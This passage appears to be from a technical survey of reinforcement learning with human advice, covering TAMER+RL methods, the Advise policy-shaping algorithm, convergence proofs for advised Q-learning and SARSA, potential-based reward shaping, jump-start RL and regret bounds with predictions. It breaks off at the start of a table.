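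Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, repeated the Mountain Car test with the four remaining methods and added a second task, Cart Pole. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it and earns a point for every step the pole stays up. They counted a method as fully successful if it beat both SARSA(λ) alone and the TAMER agent alone, in total reward and in performance at the end of training. Action biasing and control sharing met this standard in both tasks. Q augmentation met it only in Cart Pole, where it did significantly worse than those two methods. In Mountain Car, Q augmentation and reward shaping improved on SARSA(λ) but did not beat the TAMER agents on total reward. In Cart Pole, reward shaping made no significant difference even at its best β.

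Those comparisons use the best β for each method, which a designer would not know in advance. Knox and Stone therefore also compared the methods across a range of weights, measuring each method's performance at its worst setting and the width of its useful range. The methods ranked in the same order, with the two that affect only action selection first, then Q augmentation, then reward shaping. The evidence is still thin, with two small tasks, one learning algorithm and three models of human ratings, one of them trained by an author. The baseline also started from pessimistic values, which in 2010 had been its weaker setting for total reward. That could exaggerate the benefit of advice over no advice, but it does not obviously favour one way of using advice over another.

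An earlier experiment suggests why reward shaping does badly. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) compared it with action biasing when training began after 0, 20 or 60 episodes. Two of the authors acted as trainers, in 120 sessions of ten episodes each. Reward shaping helped while the trainer was present, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the trainer leaving and then took about 100 episodes to recover. Averaged over whole runs, agents scored between −98 and −104 per episode with action biasing and between −131 and −162 with reward shaping, depending on the condition.

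The explanation lies in the discount factor. When the human rating becomes part of the reward, the learned value is the sum of two parts:

Q = Q_R + Q_Ĥ, where Q_Ĥ(s₀,a₀) = Σ γᵗ Ĥ(sₜ,aₜ)

Q_R comes from the environment's reward, and Q_Ĥ adds up all the ratings the agent expects from now on. But the person had already looked ahead when giving each rating, so the sum counts the future twice. With γ = 0.9, an endless loop of moves rated +1 is worth 10, as much as the maze exit, and a bonus of this kind can change which policy earns the most. If the discount factor for the human part is 0, the sum shrinks to its first term, Ĥ(s₀,a₀), and the agent chooses argmax [Q_R + Ĥ], which is action biasing. Reward shaping and action biasing are therefore two ends of a scale set by that discount factor. The collapse came only after updates had time to pass the predicted ratings back from state to state,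 which fits this account.

Action biasing also worked with bad models. Some models would have made a pure TAMER agent loop forever from certain starting positions. Agents that combined these models with SARSA(λ) through action biasing scored −99 to −103, almost the same as agents with sound models, apparently because the learner's own values could break the loop.

### Letting the adviser step in at any time

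A weight that shrinks after each episode suits an adviser who trains the agent first and then leaves, but not one who watches first, notices a bad habit in episode 25 and wants to correct it, because the weight has fallen by then. Raising β in every state would also be wrong, because it would restore the influence of old advice in states where the agent now does well alone.

Knox and Stone's solution in 2012 was to make β depend on where the adviser has recently been training. The agent describes its situation by a set of overlapping regions of states and actions, with a number for how strongly the present situation falls in each. For every region it also keeps a trace, a number between 0 and 1. During training, the traces of the active regions rise, up to a limit of 1. When the adviser is not training, all traces decay. The weight is then

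β = c · (e · f) / ‖f‖₁

where e is the list of traces, f the list of activations, ‖f‖₁ the sum of the activations, and c a constant that sets the maximum. The fraction is a weighted average of the traces. If 90% of the activation falls in freshly trained regions with a trace of 1 and the rest in untrained regions, it comes to 0.9. With c = 1, the setting for control sharing in Cart Pole, the agent would follow the predicted ratings 90% of the time. In an untrained part of the task, the same agent would rely on its own values.

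The rise is also gradual so that an adviser who arrives in the middle of learning can see what the agent already does and approve the good parts. If Ĥ took control after the first button press, the learned behaviour would disappear before the adviser could judge it. Control sharing has a related drawback because it switches abruptly between two policies, and erratic behaviour is hard to rate.

In Knox and Stone's experiments, one of the researchers trained agents in both tasks, starting either at the first episode or after 20 episodes of unaided learning in Mountain Car and 25 in Cart Pole. A session took about 8 minutes in Mountain Car and 15 in Cart Pole, so there were only three runs per condition, too few for statistical tests. Both methods did better than SARSA(λ) alone in every condition, and even the weakest result, control sharing with a late start in Cart Pole, earned almost twice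 the unaided reward. Training from the beginning gave the highest reward over the whole run. To see whether an adviser who arrives late should erase what the agent has learned, Knox and Stone compared periods of equal length from the start of training. Agents that had first learned alone did better than those trained from the first episode in three of four comparisons and equally well in the fourth. A late adviser can therefore probably keep what the agent has learned, though three runs per condition give only an indication.

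### Treating judgements as evidence: Advise

All four TAMER+RL methods need a number for how much a rating is worth. In a game where winning earns 500 points, "right" could count as 1, 10 or 100 points, and the best value changes with the task. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) avoids the need for this number by treating "right" as a claim that the agent has just taken the best action in that state. Its algorithm, Advise, calculates how likely that claim is to be true.

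The calculation needs one parameter, the consistency C, which is the probability that a judgement is correct. Griffith and colleagues assume that the adviser knows the right answer but that the message sometimes gets garbled. A second quantity, L, is the probability that the adviser comments after an action. It describes the experimental conditions and does not appear in the formulas.

Suppose the adviser has labelled an action "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If the action really is optimal, each "right" had probability C and each "wrong" had probability 1 − C, so the probability of these labels is Cᵘ(1 − C)ᵛ. If the action is not optimal, the two swap places and the probability is (1 − C)ᵘCᵛ. Assume that both possibilities were equally likely before any feedback. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is optimal is the first of these expressions divided by the sum of the two.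 Dividing top and bottom by Cᵛ(1 − C)ᵛ leaves only the difference Δ = u − v:

P(a is optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Three "rights" and one "wrong" therefore count the same as two "rights". With no labels, or with equal numbers of each, the probability is 0.5. It is also 0.5 whenever C = 0.5, because the adviser's labels are then no better than random guesses.

This formula judges each action separately, so several actions in one state can be optimal. Griffith and colleagues preferred to assume that the adviser has exactly one best action in mind for each state. The probability of action a under the feedback policy is then proportional to

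C^(Δₐ) · (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over all other actions)

The first factor covers the labels on action a, and the second covers the labels on the other actions, which must all be wrong choices if a is best.

The last step combines the feedback policy π_F with the agent's own policy π_R:

π(s,a) ∝ π_R(s,a) × π_F(s,a)

The agent multiplies the two probabilities for each action, then divides the products by their total so that they add up to 1. Multiplication is the correct way to combine two sources of evidence when their errors are independent, and it needs no separate weight. If C is near 0.5 or there are few labels, π_F is nearly flat and the agent follows its own policy. As consistent labels accumulate, π_F becomes more sharply peaked and dominates the choice.

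### Why one best action makes such a difference

In the example state, the agent uses softmax at temperature 1 and C is 0.8. The adviser has said "right" twice after the agent moved right and has not commented on the other actions.

| | Left | Right | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own policy | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Chance of being optimal, actions judged separately | 0.5 | 0.941 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
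| Combined policy, actions judged separately | 0.509 | 0.353 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Feedback policy, one best action | 0.053 | 0.842 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Combined policy, one best action | 0.140 | 0.822 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Two words of praise raise the probability of going right from 0.225 to 0.35 if the agent judges actions separately, and to 0.82 under the other assumption. When the agent judges actions separately, praise for right leaves left's probability of being correct at 0.5. Since no probability can exceed 1, praise can at most double the weight of right compared with an action that nobody has judged. Even after a thousand "rights", the agent would go right only 37% of the time unless its own values changed.

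If only one action can be best, evidence for the action right is also evidence against the other three. The reply to the reviewers of *Policy Shaping* states that "a yes to one action is a no to other actions". Each "right" label for that action multiplies its odds against each other action by C/(1 − C), which is 4 here. Two labels multiply the odds by 16, and further labels can raise them without limit.

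Unlike praise, criticism has a similar effect under both formulas. If the adviser had instead said "wrong" twice after the agent went left, the agent would go right with probability 0.49 when judging actions separately and 0.52 when assuming that only one could be best. The separate formula can push a criticised action's probability towards 0, so it loses little information from "wrong", but it loses most of the information in praise. This is a drawback because people often prefer to praise, as the players of Sophie's Kitchen did.

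One reviewer thought the assumption of a single best action was too strong, because a state can have several good ones. The assumption does less harm than it might seem to, because the formula can still favor several actions. If the adviser praises both right and up twice, the two get equal probabilities, each 16 times that of left. But praise for one good action lowers the probability of another that the adviser hasn't mentioned, so the agent may be slow to try it.

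The same reviewer raised a harder objection: the derivation treats mistakes as random, but an expert trainer may change the standard on purpose. To teach a rat to pull a chain, the trainer first rewards it for going near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that the early praise guides exploration and that the agent's own learning takes over when the praise stops. But Advise has no mechanism for forgetting old feedback. If the agent has collected ten "rights" for approaching the chain, with C = 0.8 they multiply the odds of doing so by about a million, even after the trainer stops praising it. The agent's own values would have to favor another action very strongly to outweigh that.

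### Advise in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a 5-by-5 grid without meeting a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4-by-4 grid while avoiding two cars and two patches of water. The agent earned 500 points for winning, lost 500 for losing, and lost 1 for each step. A person marked the best action in every state, and a simulated adviser used these marks to give feedback. Where several actions were equally good, the team subtracted 10 points from all but one, so that the games satisfied the assumption that only one action is best.

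The underlying learner was Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a bell curve for each action value instead of a single number. The agent repeatedly draws a value from every curve, and its own policy gives each action a probability equal to the share of draws in which that action came out highest. Unlike softmax probabilities, these reflect how sure the agent is, so they suit the multiplication rule better. But Bayesian Q-learning tends to become certain too early, so the team had to tune an extra exploration setting by hand in each game.

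The main results cover 300 episodes in each of four conditions. The table printed in the paper swaps the values of L and C between the columns headed "reduced consistency" and "reduced frequency". The text and the labels on the learning curves give reduced consistency as L = 1 and C = 0.55, and reduced frequency as L = 0.1 and C = 1. The text also identifies the column with the worst failures as a case of reduced consistency, so the headings are right and the L and C values are misplaced. The table here corrects them. Each cell gives Pac-Man first and Frogger second. Zero means the same cumulative reward as learning without advice, and the scale is a share of the maximum possible reward.

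| Method | Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Reduced consistency (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |

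Advise did best in six of the eight comparisons. With perfect feedback in Frogger, it gained almost three times as much as the next method. Action biasing did best in Pac-Man with moderate feedback and, by an insignificant margin, in Frogger with unreliable feedback. When 45% of the labels were wrong (second column), Advise had almost no effect on performance, while the other three methods seriously harmed it in Pac-Man. At C = 0.55, a label multiplies the odds by only 1.22, so it has little influence on Advise.

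Control sharing did worst, although it had been one of the two best methods in Knox and Stone's tests. The difference probably comes from the weight. In Griffith and colleagues' version, the weight for a state and action rises by 1 with every label and falls by 0.001 at each step without one. A single label therefore raises the probability of following the feedback to 1, and 500 steps later it is still about one half. With nearly half the labels wrong, that feedback is little better than chance. Control sharing also uses only one source at a time, so the agent's own knowledge cannot offset a bad recommendation.

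The comparison favours Advise in one respect, because the researchers gave it the true value of C in each condition but tuned the other methods on perfect feedback and kept those settings throughout. They acknowledge that other settings might have worked better, and they tested this for action biasing by varying the number of points a label was worth. With moderate feedback, 500 or 1,000 points gave good results. With C = 0.55 in Pac-Man, the best setting was 0, which means ignoring the adviser. So a designer could adjust action biasing for unreliable feedback, but would need to know how unreliable it was, which is the same information that C gives Advise.

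The size of the game also affects which methods help. On a 6-by-6 Frogger grid with four cars and 33,360 labelled states, the other three methods gave almost no benefit over 50,000 episodes with their old settings, because their weights faded long before the agent finished learning. Advise still helped without any change to C, which describes the adviser rather than the game.

Nobody knows a real person's C exactly, so the researchers also tested Advise with wrong values of C when the true value was 0.8. With C set to 0.55, Advise made almost no use of the feedback. Setting C to 1.0 made learning faster in these two games, but the researchers warned that overestimating C can leave the agent with a poor policy when feedback is rare. They suggested estimating C during learning, and later work did so.

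### Advise with human teachers

Two years later, *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the simulated adviser with 26 volunteers. They played Pac-Man for five minutes and then watched five-minute videos of games, pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Everyone judged the same recorded moves, so differences in the results could not come from some people seeing a more skilful agent than others.

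The learner used ordinary Q-learning with softmax at a temperature of 1.5, and it received all of a volunteer's judgements before it started playing. The researchers set C to 0.7 for everyone and used the formula that treats each action separately. One "correct" therefore raised an action's weight from 0.5 to 0.7, and one "bad" lowered it from 0.5 to 0.3. All agents eventually mastered both boards, so the researchers scored each agent by the average quality of its policy over 1,000 games of learning, which gives faster learners higher scores.

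| Source of judgements | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated adviser | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The simulated adviser raised the score by 18 points on both boards. People raised it by 36 on the first and 59 on the second, which the researchers had not expected. They attributed the difference to the simulated adviser being based on only one way to win. They had run Q-learning until it found a policy that always won, and the adviser labelled each move right or wrong according to whether that policy would have made it. If Pac-Man took an equally good route in the other direction, the adviser labelled the move wrong. Its feedback was reliable only where there was one sensible action, such as the single way to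 escape a ghost. People recognised several winning strategies and did not discourage any of them.

The result therefore shows only that people can give better advice than a program that marks all but one good action as wrong. A program that knew every winning move might well have done better than the volunteers. Other experiments that use such a narrow program as a simulated adviser can also underestimate what people would contribute. The choice of formula probably helped the volunteers too, because when the agent judges actions separately, approval of one good route doesn't count against another.

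The 95% confidence interval for people on the first board is about 1 point either way, but it would be wider for a new group of volunteers. It is based on 780 learning runs, 30 for each volunteer, and repeated runs with one person's judgements are little help in estimating how much people differ. The volunteers also made their judgements while calmly watching recorded games. Someone advising a live agent has less time to think, and their comments affect what the agent does next.

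### What silence means

The volunteers gave no judgement on about 30% of moves. A learner can ignore these moves, but the silence may be informative. An adviser might say nothing because things were going well, because the move was too poor to deserve praise, or because they were not sure.

Cederborg and colleagues first tried to control what silence meant. After the ordinary sessions, they told half of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as criticism. Each group then judged the same videos again, mirrored left to right so they looked new. Volunteers told that silence meant "good" lost much or all of their advantage over the simulated adviser. A likely reason is that they had been told to press "correct" only when sure of the best action, which left the agent with less praise to learn from. Telling the other group that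 silence meant "bad" made little difference.

The researchers then changed how the learner interpreted silence instead, using the judgements from the sessions without instructions about it. Treating each silence as a "correct" label improved learning on both boards, even with feedback from volunteers who had been told that silence meant "bad".

People may be so used to commenting mainly on mistakes that an instruction cannot easily change the habit. Another possible explanation is that the videos showed games the researchers had played, and a person's moves in Pac-Man are usually better than random ones. When Cederborg and colleagues labelled every recorded move "good", without consulting any volunteer, the agent learned significantly better than when they labelled every move "bad". Counting silence as approval therefore steers the agent towards a competent player's moves, whatever the silent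 volunteer was thinking. If the videos had shown a beginner's moves, the same rule might have steered it towards mistakes.

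## Does advice change what the agent finally learns?

Wrong advice can lead the agent into mistakes under any of the methods described so far. For agents that keep their action values in a table, researchers have proved when those mistakes last. If advice affects only the choice of action, and the agent never stops trying the alternatives, Q-learning ends up with the same values it would have reached without advice. Advice that changes the reward or rules out actions for good can leave the agent with a worse policy permanently.

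### When Q-learning converges

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the agent's estimates approach the optimal action values with probability 1 under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent stores a separate value for each pair.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the learning rates α₁, α₂, … satisfy Σαᵢ = ∞ and Σαᵢ² < ∞.

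The sum of the learning rates has to be infinite so that the agent can recover from any starting value. The sum of their squares has to be finite so that random variation in the rewards eventually averages out. A learning rate of 1/n on the nth try meets both conditions. A constant rate of 0.5 fails the second, so the values keep fluctuating if rewards are random, but it does no harm in a task with no randomness.

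Watkins and Dayan's proof shows why the source of the actions doesn't matter. It represents the agent's experience as a deck of cards. Each card records one step (the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate α), and new cards go on top. The proof then defines a game played with this deck. To take an action in a state, the player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, uses it with probability α, and otherwise keeps searching. Using a card means collecting its reward and continuing from its next state with only the cards below it. The agent's current Q-values are exactly the optimal values of this game. As the deck grows, the game becomes more like the real task, so its optimal values approach those of the real task.

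An adviser who influences only the choice of action affects which experiences the agent learns from, but the environment still determines the reward and next state in each one. Suppose an adviser always recommends the worst action, and the agent obeys with probability ψ = 0.8 and otherwise uses epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. With four actions, the agent still chooses each one with a probability of at least 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.005, or about once in 200 visits to a state. That is often enough to keep the bad advice from changing what the agent finally learns, provided the agent keeps returning to every state.

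The guarantee does not limit how long learning takes, so bad advice can delay it for a very long time. It also applies to the agent's values, not its behaviour. An agent that obeys a bad adviser 80% of the time will behave badly even if its values are accurate. Finally, the guarantee holds only when the values are stored in a table. An agent that estimates values with a neural network fits them to the states it visits, so advice that changes which states it visits can change what it learns.

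### Advice that rules out the best action for good

Suppose the true values in the example state are 4.5 for right, 2 for left, and 0 for up and down. If the adviser permanently limits the agent to "left or up", the agent never tries right again. Its estimate for right stops changing, and it loses 2.5 points of future reward whenever it goes left.

The error can also spread to other states, because the Q-learning update takes the maximum over all actions, including the forbidden ones. If every value had started at 10 and the agent had never tried right, moves into this state would appear to be worth 9, even though the agent could never collect that reward. The designer can prevent this by taking the maximum over only the advised set. Q-learning then finds the best policy that the advised sets allow.

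An adviser with imperfect knowledge can still permanently limit the agent to a set of actions without excluding the best one. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, consider an adviser whose estimates of the action values are off by at most δ. If the set keeps every action whose estimate is within 2δ of the highest, it always contains the best action, because at worst the adviser has rated the best action δ too low and another action δ too high. Suppose right is the best action, but the adviser estimates left at 3.3, right at 3.2, and up and down at 0.5, with δ = 1.3. The set keeps left and right, so the agent can still learn that right is better.

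Every action in such a set is at most 4δ worse than the best one. Abel and colleagues state the same bound for the agent's whole future reward, but their argument covers only a single action. An agent that loses 4δ at every step can lose up to 4δ/(1 − γ) in total, which is 40δ at γ = 0.9. This does not affect the result about keeping the best action.

### Why SARSA needs bad advice to fade

SARSA updates each value using the action the agent actually takes next, so the advice affects the values it learns. Suppose an unrewarded move leads into the example state, where the adviser always says "down". The agent obeys with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the best action. Q-learning gives the move a value of 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, while SARSA gives it 0.9 × (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4.5) = 0.81. If another route is worth 2, the SARSA agent learns to avoid the example state.

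Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues proved in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (2000) that SARSA reaches the optimal values if the agent tries every action infinitely often and its choices become greedy in the limit. For this guarantee to hold, bad advice must lose its influence over time. Advice that names the best action can stay, since a greedy agent would choose that action anyway.

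Exploration also has to fade, but not too fast. If the chance of a random action on the nth visit to a state is c/n, with c between 0 and 1, it shrinks to zero but the chances still add up to infinity, so the agent never stops trying any action. With 1/n², the sum is finite, and the agent may only ever try an action a few times. For softmax, Singh and colleagues give a temperature of C/ln n, where C is the largest gap between the best action's value and any other's. With the true values in the example state, the temperature is 0.98 after 100 visits and 0.49 after 10,000. Many practical schedules lower it much faster.

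If exploration never fades, SARSA can still settle on stable values, but they are the values for an agent that always explores. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example in which one action is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9 if the agent never explores. When half of its actions are exploratory, the first is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8, because the first leads to a state where a random choice can reduce the return. Their argument extends to an agent that obeys a fixed adviser with a fixed probability. Such an agent learns the best policy for a world in which the adviser keeps interfering, which is the right policy if the adviser will stay.

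### Bonuses that change the task, and bonuses that do not

Reward shaping changes the rewards the agent learns from, so the convergence proof still applies, but to a different task. Suppose two squares, A and B, are next to each other, with the exit next to B. Reaching the exit earns 10 points and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. To encourage progress, an adviser gives 3 points for every step towards the exit and nothing for a step away. An agent that walks from A to B and out earns 3 + 0.9 × 13 = 14.7. One that shuttles between A and B forever earns 3 points every other step, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so the optimal policy is now never to leave.

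At γ = 0.9 any bonus above about 2.7 has this effect. At γ = 0.99, 0.21 is enough.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid the problem. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and gives a bonus for each move from s to s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 5 at A, 8 at B and 0 at the exit, where the episode ends. Moving from A to B gives a bonus of 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2, and moving back gives 0.9 × 5 − 8 = −3.5.

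| Total from A | No bonus | 3 points per step towards the exit | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, exit | 9 | 14.7 | 4 |
| A, B, A, B, … forever | 0 | 15.8 | −5 |

The potential-based bonus lowers both totals by 5, the potential of A. Along any route, the potential that the agent gains on entering a state is subtracted when it leaves, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. Since all actions in a state lose the same amount, their ranking does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that were not potential-based.

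Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as a learner that gets no bonuses but starts with its Q-values set to the potential. In the example, the second learner would start with a value of 5 for every action at A and 8 for every action at B. The advice is therefore a first guess that experience gradually overwrites.

A potential over states can express "B is a good place to be", but people often want to say "go right". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore let the potential depend on the action as well. In their look-ahead advice, the bonus is

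F(s,a,s′,a′) = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

where a′ is the next action. The learned values now approach Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a), and since this shift differs between actions, the agent has to add Φ back when it chooses:

a = argmax [Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a)]

Suppose Φ is 3 for right in the example state and 0 for everything else. Before learning, all stored values are 0, so adding Φ gives 3 for right and 0 for left, which favours right. After learning, the stored values are 2 for left and 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 for right. The agent would go left if it used these values alone, but adding Φ gives 2 for left and 4.5 for right, so it still goes right.

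Look-ahead advice and action biasing both add advice to the agent's values when it chooses an action. In look-ahead advice, the learned values already have the advice subtracted, so adding it back cancels it out, even if nobody ever withdraws the advice. Action biasing adds a predicted rating to values without that subtraction, so a wrong rating can distort the agent's choices until its weight fades. The reward shaping that did worst in Knox and Stone's comparison added predicted ratings to the reward, also without correcting for them.

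A live adviser's opinions also change during training. Abel and colleagues describe an extension by Devlin and Kudenko that lets a state's potential change over time while preserving the optimal policy. The bonus uses each state's potential at the time the agent visits it.

### How much time advice can save

If good advice doesn't change the final values, its benefit is faster learning. The speedup can be very large in tasks that need many correct choices in a row. For example, an agent might have to pass through ten rooms, each with two doors. The wrong door ends the episode with no reward, and the right one leads to the next room. The right door in the tenth room earns a reward of 10. If all values start at 0, they stay at 0 until the agent first succeeds, so until then epsilon-greedy and softmax both choose doors at random. The chance of ten correct choices in an episode is 1/2¹⁰, or one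 in 1,024.

Now suppose the agent follows an adviser throughout, and each piece of advice is right with a fixed probability, independently of the others.

| Source of choices | Episodes per success, 10 rooms | Episodes per success, 20 rooms | Average episodes until the first room has a value, 10 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 2,046 |
| Adviser right 90% of the time | 2.9 | 8.2 | 19 |
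| Adviser right 60% of the time | 165 | 27,000 | 411 |
| Adviser right 40% of the time | 9,500 | 91 million | 15,900 |

The last column is higher than the first because the reward moves back only one room at a time. After the first success, the agent has to reach the tenth room again before the correct door in the ninth gains a value, and the same repeats for each earlier room. Once the correct door in the first room has a value, a greedy agent takes the correct door in every room. The learned values approach the same numbers in every row. At γ = 0.9, the value of the correct door in the first room approaches 10 × 0.9⁹ = 3.87.

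Small differences in accuracy compound along the chain. Compared with flipping a coin, following an adviser who is right 60% of the time makes success about six times as frequent, while following one who is right 40% of the time makes it about one-ninth as frequent.

These figures assume that the adviser might say something different on each visit. A fixed false belief is worse for an obedient agent, which never succeeds if the adviser always recommends the wrong door in one room. An agent that follows advice with probability ψ = 0.8 and otherwise chooses at random picks the right door with probability 0.1 in that room and 0.9 in the others, so it succeeds about once in 26 episodes.

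### Starting each episode with a guide

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the general version of the chain argument. For epsilon-greedy agents whose values start at 0, some tasks require an amount of experience that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Koenig and Simmons showed this in 1993 using a similar chain called a combination lock.

The proposed remedy is a guide policy, which can come from demonstrations, earlier training or a hand-written program. The guide controls the first h steps of each episode, and the learner explores from there. At first h covers almost the whole task, so the learner only has to learn the end of it. Each time the combined performance passes a threshold, h shrinks and the learner takes over earlier, until it controls the whole episode.

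In the ten-room chain with a guide that is right 90% of the time, the guide first handles nine rooms and the learner tries doors in the tenth. Once the learner has found the right door, the guide handles only the first eight rooms, and so on. If each handover happens immediately, the process takes about 34 episodes on average. That is slower than obeying the same guide throughout, but the learner tests each choice itself, so it doesn't matter if the guide always picks the wrong door in the tenth room.

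The theory reflects this. The guide does not have to choose good actions everywhere, but it has to reach the states that an optimal policy would visit. Uchendu and colleagues measure this with a coverage ratio, here called κ: the largest factor by which an optimal policy is more likely than the guide to be in any given state at any given step. For a simplified version of the method, they prove that the shortfall from optimal reward is at most of the order of

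κ · H^(5/2) · S^(1/2) · A / T^(1/2)

where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the amount of experience. For a fixed κ, the experience needed grows only as a power of H.

However, κ may depend on H. In the ten-room chain, a guide that is right 90% of the time reaches the last room in 39% of episodes, so κ is 2.6. With 100 rooms, κ would be about 34,000. A guide that always fails in the fifth room never reaches the later ones, so κ is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Uchendu and colleagues point out that a deliberately bad guide, such as one trained to stand still in a maze, could make learning slower than random exploration until the guide hands over control.

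One experiment, which fits the emphasis on coverage, compared the gradual handover with a version that picked h at random in each episode. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to grasp a particular object, with 2,000 demonstrations to train the guide, the final success rate was 52% for the gradual version and 57% for the random one. The gradual version learned faster early on, but reaching useful states seems to have mattered more than the order in which the learner practised from them.

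Advice is not the only way to avoid the exponential learning time that naive exploration causes. Suppose the values in the ten-room chain start at 10 instead of 0, and the learning rate is 1. Each wrong door's value then drops to 0 the first time the agent tries it, while the right doors keep positive values, so a greedy agent fails at most ten times before it succeeds. More general methods of this kind work without a guide by favouring actions whose values are still uncertain. But they are hard to apply with neural networks because the agent has to measure that uncertainty.

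### What imperfect predictions are worth

Advice can still help a learner that already explores efficiently. Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, study a learner that starts with a prediction, Q̃, of the optimal value of each action in each state at each step of an episode. They measure performance by regret, the total reward the learner loses compared with following the optimal policy from the beginning. Without predictions, the best regret bounds grow with √(SAT), where T is now the total number of steps.

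Which predictions are wrong matters more than how many are. If the predictions in the example state are 2 for left, 1 for right and 0 for the rest, only one of the four is wrong. But that error makes the best action look worse than left, so a learner that trusted the predictions would always go left. Golowich and Moitra therefore require the predictions to be a "distillation" of the true values. In the exact form, the prediction for the best action in every state must be at least as high as its true value. A looser form requires only that there be some nearly optimal action whose value the predictions do not greatly underestimate.

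Predictions of 5 for left, 4.5 for right, 1 for up and 3 for down satisfy the condition, although three of them are wrong. The errors for up and down are harmless because both predictions are below 4.5, the true value of the best action. Only the prediction for left can mislead the learner. Golowich and Moitra group such misleading actions into a fooling set, F, which contains every suboptimal action whose prediction is at least as high as the true value of the best action, and every best action whose prediction is too high.

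If the learner knows that the predictions are a distillation, the size of the fooling set replaces the number of state-action pairs in the bound. Leaving out logarithmic factors, and assuming one best action per state, the results are:

| What the learner has | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|
| No predictions, an earlier algorithm | √(H⁵·S·A·T) |
| A known distillation | √(H⁵·\|F\|·T) |
| Possibly a distillation, and it is one | √(λ·H¹⁰·S·A·T) + √(H⁵·\|F\|·T) |
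| Possibly a distillation, but the predictions are arbitrary | √(H¹⁰·S·A·T/λ) |

With 1,000 states, four actions and 40 misleading entries, the second bound is a tenth of the first. Another set of bounds depends on how much worse each suboptimal action is than the best one. Predictions improve these bounds similarly, because the sum runs over the fooling set instead of all suboptimal actions.

The last two rows describe a single algorithm that has no information about whether its predictions are accurate. For each action it keeps an upper and a lower bound on the true value, and it discards actions whose upper bound falls below another action's lower bound. In each state it first ignores the predictions and explores the actions whose values are most uncertain. It then takes the remaining action with the highest predicted value, revising the predictions as it learns. The parameter λ, between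 0 and 1, controls how long the first phase lasts. Without that phase, the learner could choose the second-best action forever if the prediction for the best one were too low.

Reducing λ from 1 to 0.01 makes the first term for good predictions ten times smaller and the bound for arbitrary predictions ten times larger. But for any fixed λ, regret grows only as √T, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero even if the predictions are arbitrary. Misleading advice therefore delays this learner but does not change what it finally learns.

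The bounds are more useful for showing which factors matter than for planning an experiment. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed T. With 1,000 states, four actions, episodes of ten steps and λ = 1, the bound for arbitrary predictions drops below T only after about 40 trillion steps. Golowich and Moitra did not try to reduce the dependence on H.

No person could write down a value for every action in every state, and the suggested sources for these values are simulators, earlier clinical trials and related tasks. But a designer could turn an adviser's sets of actions into predictions by giving advised actions the highest possible value and all others 0. The predictions are then a distillation if every set includes the best action, and the fooling set contains at most the advised actions. Advising two actions out of four would reduce the bound to roughly what it would be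 if the agent had only two actions. If a set left out the best action, the agent could still find it in the exploration phase, unlike an agent permanently restricted to the advised set.

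## How much faster do advised agents learn, and do they end up better?

Advice that affects only which actions a tabular Q-learner takes should speed up learning without changing what the agent finally learns. The experimental evidence on speed is fairly good, but the evidence on final performance is much weaker because many experiments end too early to measure it or score the agent while the adviser is still helping. Results also depend heavily on whether the adviser was a person or a program.

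### How one gain can have several sizes

Suppose an unaided agent's score per episode rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 80 episodes and then stays there. With advice, the agent reaches 10 in 40 episodes. This halves the learning time, but the other measures of the gain depend on when the experiment ends.

| Training stops after | Last score, unaided | Last score, advised | Total, unaided | Total, advised |
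|---|---|---|---|---|
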